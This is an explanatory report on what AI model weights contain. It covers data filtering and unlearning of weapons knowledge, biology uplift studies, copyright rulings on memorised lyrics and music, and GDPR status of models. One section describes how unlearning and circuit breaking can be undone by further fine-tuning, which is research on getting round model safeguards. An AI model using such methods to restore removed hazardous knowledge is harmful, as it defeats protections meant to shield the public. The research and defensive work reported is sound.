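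Researchers at Anthropic reported a smaller effect in August 2025, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced their model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on other tasks. Other leading developers have said they also filter their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none has given precise details of what it removed or how it checked that the filtering worked.

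Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for preventing bad behaviour. Two other groups removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request, but can learn a particular scientific finding only from a small number of documents. If they are right, technical data is a good candidate for filtering, at least when developers can recognise it.

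Some biological models are trained on genetic sequences instead of prose, and developers have filtered this data too. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model released in 2025 that predicts DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model performed poorly on those viruses. Later that year, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al.) found that further training on viral sequences restored some of the missing ability, including on a virus that was not in the added data. The restored ability was modest, but public databases hold many viral genomes, so a shortage of training material is less of an obstacle here than it might be for an attacker in the text experiments.

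### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Retraining a large model without certain documents is expensive, so many researchers have tried to take the knowledge out afterwards. Li and colleagues published an early unlearning method together with WMDP. It relies on the numbers that a model's layers compute as it reads a piece of text, called activations. The researchers adjust the weights to reduce a total made up of two errors:

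L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The first term is large when the model's activations on hazardous text are far from a target, which the researchers chose to resemble a novice's activations. The second term is large when the activations on ordinary text differ from what they were before this training. The number α sets how much the second term counts. Training reduces both terms, so the model should lose its knowledge of the hazardous subject and keep everything else.

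The scores suggest that it did. The last column shows results on MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects. Chance is 25% throughout.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, after unlearning | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi 34B, after unlearning | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

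Unlearning only slightly reduced the Zephyr model's general knowledge, but the model lost much of what it knew about related subjects such as introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need.

A model might have knowledge that its answers don't reveal, so Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to pick out the right answer from the activations of the unlearned models. The classifier did only slightly better than chance, and they concluded that their unlearning method had done more than hide the information. They also reported that the method does not prevent an open-weight model from relearning the material.

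Deeb and Roger challenged that conclusion later in 2024, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They split the facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten into two groups, so that nobody could infer one group from the other. After they retrained the model on the first group, it recovered most of its original accuracy on the second, with the unlearning methods they tested.

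If a woman says she has forgotten her twenty cousins' birthdays, but recites ten of them after being reminded of the other ten, she must have remembered those ten all along, because she couldn't have deduced them. By the same reasoning, the second group of facts must still have been in the model's weights, and unlearning had mostly made them harder to reach. In 2023, Jain and colleagues similarly described further training as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

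O'Brien and colleagues found still clearer evidence in 2025. They applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, to their unfiltered model. Its scores on the biology questions fell about as far as those of the filtered models. They then trained both kinds of model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores stayed where they were, but the circuit-broken model soon began answering the hazardous questions again. The articles are very unlikely to have taught it specialist virology, so the knowledge must have survived in its weights.

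This gives inspectors a way to tell a model that never learned something from one that has only stopped showing it. Two models can differ in this way even if their WMDP scores are identical. The distinction matters most for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model also gets any knowledge hidden in it, and may recover that knowledge by accident while adapting the model for an ordinary purpose.

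More recent methods have made removal harder to undo, mostly by doing it closer to the original training. Lee and colleagues (2025) trained new models to imitate an existing one on filtered material, so that the new weights never held the unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept, since the models had at most 500 million parameters. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues steered hazardous material into a chosen set of weights during training and then erased those weights. Recovering the knowledge took seven times as much further training as with a standard unlearning method. These experiments also used small models.

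Combining methods also helps. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering kept the facts out of the weights, while circuit breaking made a model worse at using hazardous passages in its prompt. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text. *Distinguishable Deletion*, from May 2026, tries to combine erasing knowledge with teaching the model to refuse. Like most such work, it reports accuracy on WMDP, where a low score could mean that the knowledge is gone or only hidden.

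### Facts that no training document states

A developer might remove every document that states a hazardous fact and still end up with a model that can supply it. Treutlein and colleagues showed how in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They further trained a language model on statements that each gave the distance between a known city and a city identified only by a code name. None of the statements revealed which city the code name referred to, but the model could afterwards identify it as Paris and answer other questions about it. It did this without any of the distances in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning before answering.

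A person with a map could do the same. One distance puts the city somewhere on a circle, a second narrows it to two points, and a third usually shows which point is right. The model's result is surprising because it came from separate training examples that never appeared together in a prompt. In other experiments, models trained on the results of single coin flips could correctly answer whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers could write out the formula that connected them. The models were unreliable at this, especially when they were smaller or the hidden pattern was complicated.

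These results weaken the claim that weights hold only what the developer put in. The claim is still true in a sense, because the distances imply that the city is Paris. But the developer could have read every training document without finding the name, and a filter that checks each document separately would have passed them all. Even an accurate list of the training data is therefore an incomplete guide to what the weights contain.

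A model can't work out every hazardous fact this way, because many are results of particular experiments and can't be deduced from general biology. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on a great deal of ordinary science and still answered the hazardous questions no better than chance. This is good evidence against the idea that models can simply reconstruct the removed facts. But these models were small, and a more capable one might deduce more from the same remaining text.

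A model can also combine facts while it is answering to reach a conclusion it never stored. Just Security emphasizes this possibility, arguing that models can draw on scattered public information to produce controlled information that no single source contains. It quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who called such models "a reasoning engine, not a fact database". Altman overstates the contrast, since models have turned out to store many facts and whole books. But his point about reasoning raises a problem for a developer who says that a model was trained only on public text, because the claim may be true and the model may still be able to produce something that was never public.

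### From information to practical help

Accurate information may be of little use to someone who can't act on it. Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs*, asked whether a model only repackages what is already online or can also pass on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up by doing a job and that novices often lack. In Stewart's view, a model that lists the steps of a production process adds little to what is in books, but one that can diagnose why a user's attempt failed might add a good deal.

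By early 2025, models were already very good at answering written questions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. If written tests were a good guide to how much a model helps in practice, a beginner using such a model should have become a fairly capable laboratory worker.

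Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the companies' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had equipment and materials but no instructions.

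Few people in either group completed the three core tasks: four of the 77 with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample, and its members tended to get further before they got stuck. When the researchers pooled all the results, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

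The study was too small to support a stronger conclusion. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, but so few participants succeeded that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results still make it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned beginners into competent virologists. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

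Novices gained far more from models in work done entirely on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biology problems. A commentary called *Novice Uplift?* objects that the multiplier makes the gain sound better than it is, because accuracy rose from about 5% to only 17%. Both descriptions are correct. Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. This result is more informative about what the weights hold, because it shows that the models could produce better answers than the novices got from them.

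The UK government's AI Security Institute has reported stronger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute also says that novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models were better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting. The fivefold figure concerns writing a plan, while the trial by Hong and colleagues measured carrying one out, so the two don't conflict. The claim about laboratory tasks is harder to reconcile with the trial's results. However, success with a model's help doesn't show how much the model contributed unless we also know how similar people did without it.

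*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, November 2026) offered another explanation for the trial's disappointing results. They reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on one task that required choosing the right materials before starting work. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made poor laboratory work look like the cause.

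But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 31 of the 60 used the wrong materials or the wrong method in their final attempt. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. Some of the other 31 might have failed anyway. The models had often given bad advice on a problem that needed no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they think a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

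The reanalysis changes what the trial shows about the weights. Because the advice participants received was often wrong, the trial partly shows that models from mid-2025 lacked the information or failed to apply it. If participants had received good advice and failed to carry it out, the trial would show that information is not enough. The trial is therefore a poor basis for assuming that the need for practical skill will keep protecting against misuse as models improve.

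AI still seems to be weak at laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026) covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Part of the difficulty is that real experiments are messier than test questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built on published figures may miss the ambiguous images and failed experiments that scientists deal with every day.

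In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested a different skill, deciding which experiment to do next. They took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and graded their choices against what the scientists had decided. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. But when the researchers added a one-sentence hint, the models' answers showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

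## When copyright law treats weights as a copy

Courts have yet to rule on whether weights contain weapons information, but they have started to rule on whether they contain songs and photographs. Because copyright protects only expression, such as wording or a melody, these cases are about memorization. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics to nine songs. Nobody asked the London judge to decide whether the model had memorized Getty's photographs, so the two rulings conflict much less than they seem to.

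### The American definition

The US Copyright Act (17 USC 101) defines "copies" as material objects in which a work is "fixed" and from which people can perceive, reproduce or communicate it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A judge applying this definition to a weights file must decide whether the work is fixed in the file and whether a machine can retrieve it. Infringement also requires copying enough of the work, so the judge must also decide how much of it the file contains.

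Fixation means that the work is embodied in something stable enough to last for "more than transitory duration". In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a cable company's buffer did not meet this requirement because it stored each moment of a programme for at most 1.2 seconds. A weights file lasts until somebody changes or deletes it, so it meets the duration requirement. It is harder to decide whether a file fixes a *work* when it holds only numbers that make some words more probable than others.

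In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), a company sold extra levels that players had built for the video game *Duke Nukem 3D*. The files contained no pictures, only instructions for where to place the game's own pictures. The appeals court held that the files infringed because they described the resulting scenes in exact detail. By that reasoning, weights could infringe a book's copyright without storing its letters in order, as long as they specified the text precisely enough. But the game files produced the same scene every time, while the output of many models varies.

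In 1908 the Supreme Court held that a player-piano roll was not a copy of a tune, because people could not read the music from the holes in the paper. Congress rejected that rule in 1976, when it wrote the present definition of a copy and included the phrase about machines. People cannot read text directly from a weights file either, so it too needs a machine. Unlike a piano roll, it also needs a prompt, and the same prompt may produce different text on each run.

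Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model's weights count as a copy of a text only if the chance of producing that text is high enough to rule out coincidence. If any chance above zero were enough, a program that produces random output would be a copy of every book ever written, because it has some chance of producing any text of a given length. Lemley and Cooper, who expect courts to require easy extraction as well, call that result unsatisfying as policy.

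The two standards can give opposite answers when a model has memorized a passage that nobody could extract in practice. The model would contain a copy if ruling out coincidence is enough, but not if extraction has to be easy. Lemley discloses that he has represented the defendants in several of the main American AI cases, though he had no clients by July 2026.

The amount that counts as substantial is fairly small. Under US law, a copy need only be substantially similar to the original in its protected expression, not identical. The EU Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that an eleven-word extract may be protected if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. A model that has memorized only part of a novel can therefore hold a copy of that part, although a handful of popular quotations may not be enough.

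The U.S. Copyright Office wrote in a pre-publication report on AI training, issued in May 2025, that whether a model's weights count as a copy of a work depends on whether the model has retained or memorized substantial protectable expression from that work. If it has, the Office saw a strong argument that anyone who copies the weights also copies the memorized work.

Lemley and Cooper object that the Copyright Office had no case to support its view that anything contained in fixed weights is a fixed copy. The objection seems fair, because a file can be stable without containing a particular work in a form the statute recognises. Judges may find the Office's view persuasive, but they are not required to follow it.

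### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including works associated with the German singers Herbert Grönemeyer and Helene Fischer. GEMA had asked ChatGPT in simple prompts for the lyrics by song title, with web search switched off, and the chatbot had supplied them, sometimes with mistakes.

OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts. It said the weights reflect what a model has learned from the training data as a whole, so nobody can point to where the lyrics are. It also argued that the text came into existence only when a user asked for it, and that the user was therefore responsible for any copying.

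The judges concluded from the chatbot's output that the lyrics had to be in the model's weights. The lyrics had been in the training data, the chatbot's answers matched them, and the texts were too long and complex to match by accident. Researchers use the same argument to show memorization, and it is strongest here because a user who types only a title supplies almost none of the text. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court noted that the probabilities of the memorized tokens were "often close to 100%".

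The court found that the model contained the lyrics, and did not think it mattered that nobody could locate them within it. EU law lets authors control reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the court held that probability values count as a form. To count as a reproduction, it was enough that a person could perceive the lyrics with technical help.

OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text to find patterns. EU law allows people to copy works they can lawfully access for this purpose, unless the owner has objected in the proper way. The judges accepted that the exception can cover the copying needed to assemble and prepare training data. But they held that it does not cover a copy of the lyrics that remains in the finished model, because that copy serves no further analysis.

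Particle.news' *Munich Court Rules ChatGPT Violated Copyright Over German Song Lyrics* reports that the court found the lyrics in both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing them, pay damages and disclose information about its training. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the users' questions had been so simple. It dismissed GEMA's claim that ChatGPT harmed songwriters by attributing garbled lyrics to them.

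Some copyright specialists reject the reasoning about storage. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they argue that a model holds information in scattered fragments and assembles them only when prompted, so no work ever takes sufficiently material form inside it. This argument seems weak for famous lyrics. Computers routinely scatter the pieces of a file across a disk, and the file is still there. The argument also doesn't explain why a title alone should make the model assemble those particular words in that order.

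The critics have a stronger case if the ruling is read to cover training data in general. The nine songs were well known, with lyrics posted on many websites, and such repetition causes memorization. The judges could reasonably find that GPT-4 contained "Atemlos durch die Nacht" without implying that it contained an obscure song from the same collection.

OpenAI appealed. In August 2026 the case was still before the higher court, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

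### A song that took 176 attempts

The same Munich chamber went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled mostly in GEMA's favour against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The case concerned the compositions of six songs, including "Rasputin", "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young". Suno conceded that its training data included the songs, which it had recorded from YouTube, but argued that its weights held only general statistical patterns.

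To test this, GEMA's staff and lawyers gave the generator a song's original lyrics, a title and a musical style, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that they had to submit the same prompt 176 times to get the disputed version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan". The other disputed versions took 14, 12, 8 and 4 attempts. Taken at face value, these counts imply match rates from about 0.6% (one in 176) to 25% (one in 4).

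The judges still held that the songs were in the model. They reasoned that the randomness comes from the decoding procedure, not the weights. They compared the weights to MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard detail and still count as copies. But GEMA lost one claim because of the 176 attempts. The right to make a work "available" covers works that people can get at a time of their own choosing, and the judges didn't think this described a song that might take 176 attempts to produce. GEMA won instead on a broader right of communication to the public.

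The output is weaker evidence of storage here than in the OpenAI case, because some matches could be coincidences. If each attempt had a 1 in 200 chance of matching by coincidence, the chance of at least one match in 176 attempts would be about 59%. The lyrics in the prompt also reveal something about a song's rhythm.

A researcher would want to test how closely the generator matched the tunes of songs released after its training, given their lyrics and the same number of attempts. PPC Land does not mention such a test. The judges compared the music themselves and refused Suno's requests for expert evidence. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* describes the outputs as largely matching the originals in melody, harmony and rhythm. A match that close over a whole song would be far less likely than 1 in 200 by chance. Even so, the songs that took only a few attempts are better evidence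 than those that took more than a hundred.

The chamber said that if nobody can currently prevent memorization, the text and data mining exception does not cover training on copyrighted data at all. A company could therefore lose the exception for its entire training set because its model memorized a few works. However, the judges also wrote that "Not all models memorize their training data." They declined to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice, and the judgment was open to appeal.

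Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that the judges were able to find that copying had taken place in Germany because Suno stored versions of its model on servers there. Bristows also calls the judgment the first in Europe to hold that training done entirely outside the EU can create liability under German copyright law.

### Getty's photographs in London

Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, began a much broader case against Stability AI in 2023. It accused the company of copying millions of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability showed that the training had taken place in the United States, where a British court had no power to rule on it, according to Complete Music Update's *Judgement in Getty's UK lawsuit against Stability underscores growing gap*. Getty dropped that claim, and it also dropped its copyright claim about the images that users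 generated, after Stability had blocked the relevant prompts.

Getty's remaining claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into Britain by letting people there download the weights. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article can be an infringing copy if *making* it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The rule stops people from having pirated DVDs pressed in a country with looser laws and then shipping them in. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy under the same rule, even if they contained no photographs, because training the model in Britain would have involved copying Getty's photographs there.

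Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store its pictures, and the judge, Joanna Smith, took this as settled when she turned to the statute. Neither side had asked her to test what the model had memorized, so her statement that it does not store Getty's works is a poor guide to what image generators memorize. Lemley and Cooper cite earlier research that had extracted training images from Stable Diffusion.

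Smith first agreed with Getty that an "article" need not be a physical object, so electronic files, including weights, can be infringing copies. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and that a file that has never contained the work is not one, no matter how much copying went into making it. If a student illegally photocopies textbooks to prepare for an exam, the photocopies infringe, but the exam answers are not copies of the textbooks. An earlier case had treated a computer's memory chip as an infringing copy while it briefly held a pirated game. Smith distinguished that case because, on the facts before her, the weights had never held a photograph, even briefly.

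Getty did win a small part of its separate trade mark claim, because some early versions of the model had produced images with marks resembling the Getty and iStock watermarks. Those versions had clearly retained something from the watermarked pictures, but Getty's copyright was in the photographs, not the watermarks. The model probably memorized the watermarks because they appeared on so many pictures, and repetition is the usual reason for memorization.

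Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, as Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026* reports. The issue is whether a model can be an "infringing copy" under the 1988 Act, according to Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for November 2026. No decision was public by early December. A win for Getty could mean that British law prohibits importing some models even if they hold no copies of training data, so it would not establish that weights hold such copies.

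### How far the rulings conflict

A comparison of the German and British cases shows that they conflict less than PPC Land suggests when it describes the courts as giving two readings of the same technical question.

| | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *GEMA v Suno* | *Getty v Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Lyrics of nine songs | Music of six songs | Photographs |
| Did the claimant say the weights stored the works? | Yes | Yes | No |
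| Evidence of storage | Lyrics produced from simple questions | Similar music produced after 4 to 176 prompts | None offered |
| Legal issue | Whether storage in the model is a reproduction | The same, plus training in the US | Whether imported weights are an "infringing copy" |
| Result | The model contains copies | The model contains copies | The model is not an infringing copy |

The Munich judges and Smith could both be right, because they started from different premises about whether the models contained the works. The Munich judges found that particular works were in particular models and held that this was reproduction. Smith held that the model was not an infringing copy, but she assumed that it did not contain the works. She accepted that a file can be an infringing copy, so on her reading of the Act, a model that had memorized a Getty photograph might well have been one.

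The two rulings are still in some tension. Smith accepted a general description of weights as the product of patterns learned in training, which is close to what OpenAI told the Munich court. The German judges rejected that description because they could see the lyrics in the model's output. A general account of how models work can't show whether a model has memorized a given work, and neither side in London tested this by experiment.

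### The Gemini case in Luxembourg

The EU Court of Justice could settle the matter for all member states, but its first case on generative AI may not do so. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over the use of its news articles by the chatbot Gemini, and a Budapest court referred four questions to the EU court. Two concern training, and the other two concern Gemini's answers, which can draw on articles it retrieves from the web while responding.

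On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended that the judges not answer the questions about training (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The publisher was also relying on a special right that covers only the "online use" of press publications, which in his view does not include training.

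Szpunar discussed training at length anyway, but warned that some of his views on it were provisional. He holds that training on protected works involves reproducing them, and he treats the training process separately from the finished model. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar considers the text and data mining exception to cover most training, provided that the developer had lawful access to the works and did not take them from obvious pirate sites.

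That is more favorable to developers than the *Suno* judgment. It doesn't necessarily contradict the *OpenAI* judgment. The judges in that case accepted that the exception can cover preparing the training data and objected only to copies that remain in the weights.

Szpunar's main advice concerns retrieval. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he thinks Gemini's use of publishers' articles to answer questions may breach copyright rules. When a chatbot fetches an article and paraphrases it, the text comes from the web, so the answer isn't evidence of what the weights contain. The judges often follow such opinions but don't have to. If they follow this one, their judgment will probably leave open whether weights can be copies.

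### What American courts have decided

Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending US lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, but report that no US court has yet ruled on whether a model is a copy. Early plaintiffs made the cruder argument that a model is an infringing adaptation of everything its developer trained it on. Judges mostly dismissed this claim. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called the theory "nonsensical" because nobody could understand Meta's Llama models as a retelling of the plaintiffs' books.

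A more careful version of this claim survived a motion to dismiss in August 2024. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, several artists alleged that Stable Diffusion contained compressed copies of their pictures. Judge William Orrick held that storing the pictures as mathematical representations would not defeat the claim at that stage. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's facts are true, so he did not decide whether the model contained the pictures.

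In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors said that Anthropic's models held compressed copies of their books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup assumed this was true and still ruled that training the models was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unauthorised copying, especially for a new purpose. The authors had not claimed that Claude ever gave their text to users. Another American court might therefore hold that a model contains a copy of a novel and that the developer may keep it there.

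The Munich judges did their own analysis under US law and rejected fair use for Suno. They distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because nobody in those cases had shown outputs that closely resembled the works. American judges don't have to follow a German court's reading of US law, but the distinction is a natural one, and claimants who can show long passages of their works in a model's output are likely to rely on it.

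### Orders to destroy a model

When a copyright owner wins in the United States, the court may award money and, under 17 USC 503, order the destruction of infringing copies and of the "plates, molds, matrices, masters" and other articles used to make them. If a model's weights contain a copy of a novel, a court might order the file destroyed as an infringing copy. If they don't, but the model still produces infringing text, the owner could argue that the weights are like a printing plate. This argument might let the owner seek destruction without proving that the weights contain a copy.

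When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its articles. The statute uses the word "may", so a judge can refuse such a request. A judge would have good reasons to hesitate, because a large model has many uses unrelated to the newspaper, and an order to block certain outputs or pay for a licence might protect the newspaper well enough. When Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case for at least $1.5 billion, it agreed to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but not its models.

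German law also lets copyright owners demand the destruction of unlawful copies, unless this would be disproportionate. GEMA won a narrower remedy against Suno, though it is not much easier to comply with. The judges ordered the company to stop storing the six songs in the model, as parameters or in any other form, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Filtering the outputs would not satisfy that order, since the songs would still be in the weights.

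Suno could withdraw the affected versions or train new ones without the songs. It could also try unlearning, but experiments on text models suggest that unlearning often makes information harder to reach without removing it. A court that relies on outputs to decide whether a model stores the songs might accept one that no longer produces them, even if a better test would find them in the weights.

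An order against the developer of an open-weight model would not remove the copies people have downloaded. If the weights contain a protected work, though, the copyright owner could in principle sue those people one at a time.

### A copy of some works and not of others

These laws allow a court to treat a model as a copy of some works in its training data but not others. A court could hold that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which it reproduces almost in full, but not of *Sandman Slim*, which it has barely memorized. The author of *Sandman Slim*, Richard Kadrey, could still object to the copies Meta made while assembling its training data, but he would have a much weaker claim that Meta infringes his copyright by distributing the weights.

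Claimants would therefore have to prove their cases one work at a time. That complicates a class action, in which a few authors sue on behalf of thousands, because a model's memorization of one member's bestseller is weak evidence that it has memorized another member's out-of-print memoir. Whether a work has been memorized can also differ between models trained on the same data, since larger models usually memorize more.

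Even for a single work, whether the weights count as a copy depends on where a court sets the threshold. "Atemlos durch die Nacht" appeared once in 176 attempts, and the Munich judges counted it as a copy. An American judge who required extraction to be straightforward might find that a model contains "Daddy Cool" but not "Atemlos", although both songs were in the same training data.

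## When weights count as personal data, and orders to delete models

A model can reveal where somebody lives without reproducing a sentence of its training data. Copyright does not cover that, because an address is a fact, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. It applies to "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", in any wording or format, whether or not the information is accurate. Regulators consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify a person when deciding whether that person is identifiable. If nobody could identify the person by such means, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply.

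Whether model weights count as personal data depends on how likely it is that someone can get information about a person out of the model. One could ask the same about weapons information. If the weights are personal data, a company that merely stores a downloaded copy needs a legal basis, and the people concerned may be able to demand access, correction or erasure. If they aren't, the company has to consider only what users type in and what the model produces.

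### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a July discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, argues that language models never store personal data. Its main argument concerns tokens, the fragments of text that models process. A model processes the name "Mia Müller" as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which tells you anything about a woman with that name. The weights reflect that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about German. The EU Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or something they own. The commissioner holds that tokens and the relationships between them do not, so it makes no difference how easily anyone can extract a name. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar position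 in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

The same argument would apply to a text file containing Mia's address, since its characters also mean nothing separately, yet nobody doubts that the file is personal data. If the weights make her street and house number likely after her name and unlikely after other names, they hold information about her. The commissioner also correctly points out that weights differ from an encrypted file, since no key restores all the training data. But a model may still return some of that data, as the *Harry Potter* example shows.

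The commissioner's second argument is stronger. Under EU case law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks require expertise and time, and a researcher usually needs the original training data to check whether an output is real. Getting around a developer's safeguards may also be illegal in Germany. The commissioner mentions a research team that spent only $200 on 25 million queries, but says this figure leaves out the researchers' time and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

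That may be a fair account of what studying memorization in general requires, but someone looking for one woman's address has an easier job, because they can check a likely answer in a phone book or by going to the address.

The commissioner accepts that a chatbot's *output* can be personal data. If a chatbot gives false information about Mia, she can ask the company running it to correct the output, but her rights do not extend to the model itself. The commissioner also concludes that a company may use a model that its developer trained unlawfully, because only the developer broke the law.

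### The European Data Protection Board's test

Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national authorities, to settle the matter. In December 2024, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* rejected any general rule that models are anonymous. The Board wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in mathematical form, and that people can sometimes extract it.

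Some models are never anonymous, such as one that a developer has trained to imitate a particular person's voice. For models not designed to give out personal data, regulators must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in its training data: that someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model, and that someone obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The EDPB describes the required likelihood as "insignificant", and gives five factors for judging which means of identification people are reasonably likely to use:

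- the training data, the model and the training method, including how unusual and precise the records are
- the setting in which the developer releases or uses the model, including any limits on access
- the additional information that someone would need to identify the person
- the cost and time of getting that information
- the technology available now and how it is likely to develop

A model that only a company's employees can use may therefore need less testing than one open to the public. Output filters help prevent people from extracting personal data through queries, but the Board notes that they may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model. They therefore do little to help a developer show that an open-weight model is anonymous.

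The developer has to supply the evidence, and regulators should check which sources it used or excluded, how it removed personal data before training, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. They should also ask for the results of attacks on the model, including attempts to make it reproduce training text and to work out whether a given person's data was used. The records should show who ran these tests, when and how, along with the ratio of training data to parameters.

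The EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested, and the same caution applies to failed extraction. But here the uncertainty counts against the developer, because it has to support its claim that the model is anonymous, whereas a novelist suing for copyright infringement has to prove that the model contains her book. If the regulator can't confirm that the safeguards worked, it may find that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted anything.

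### Personal data for one holder, anonymous for another

In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The case concerned comments that an EU banking agency had passed to an accounting firm under code numbers. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) applied the ruling in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). According to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), anonymity now depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it.

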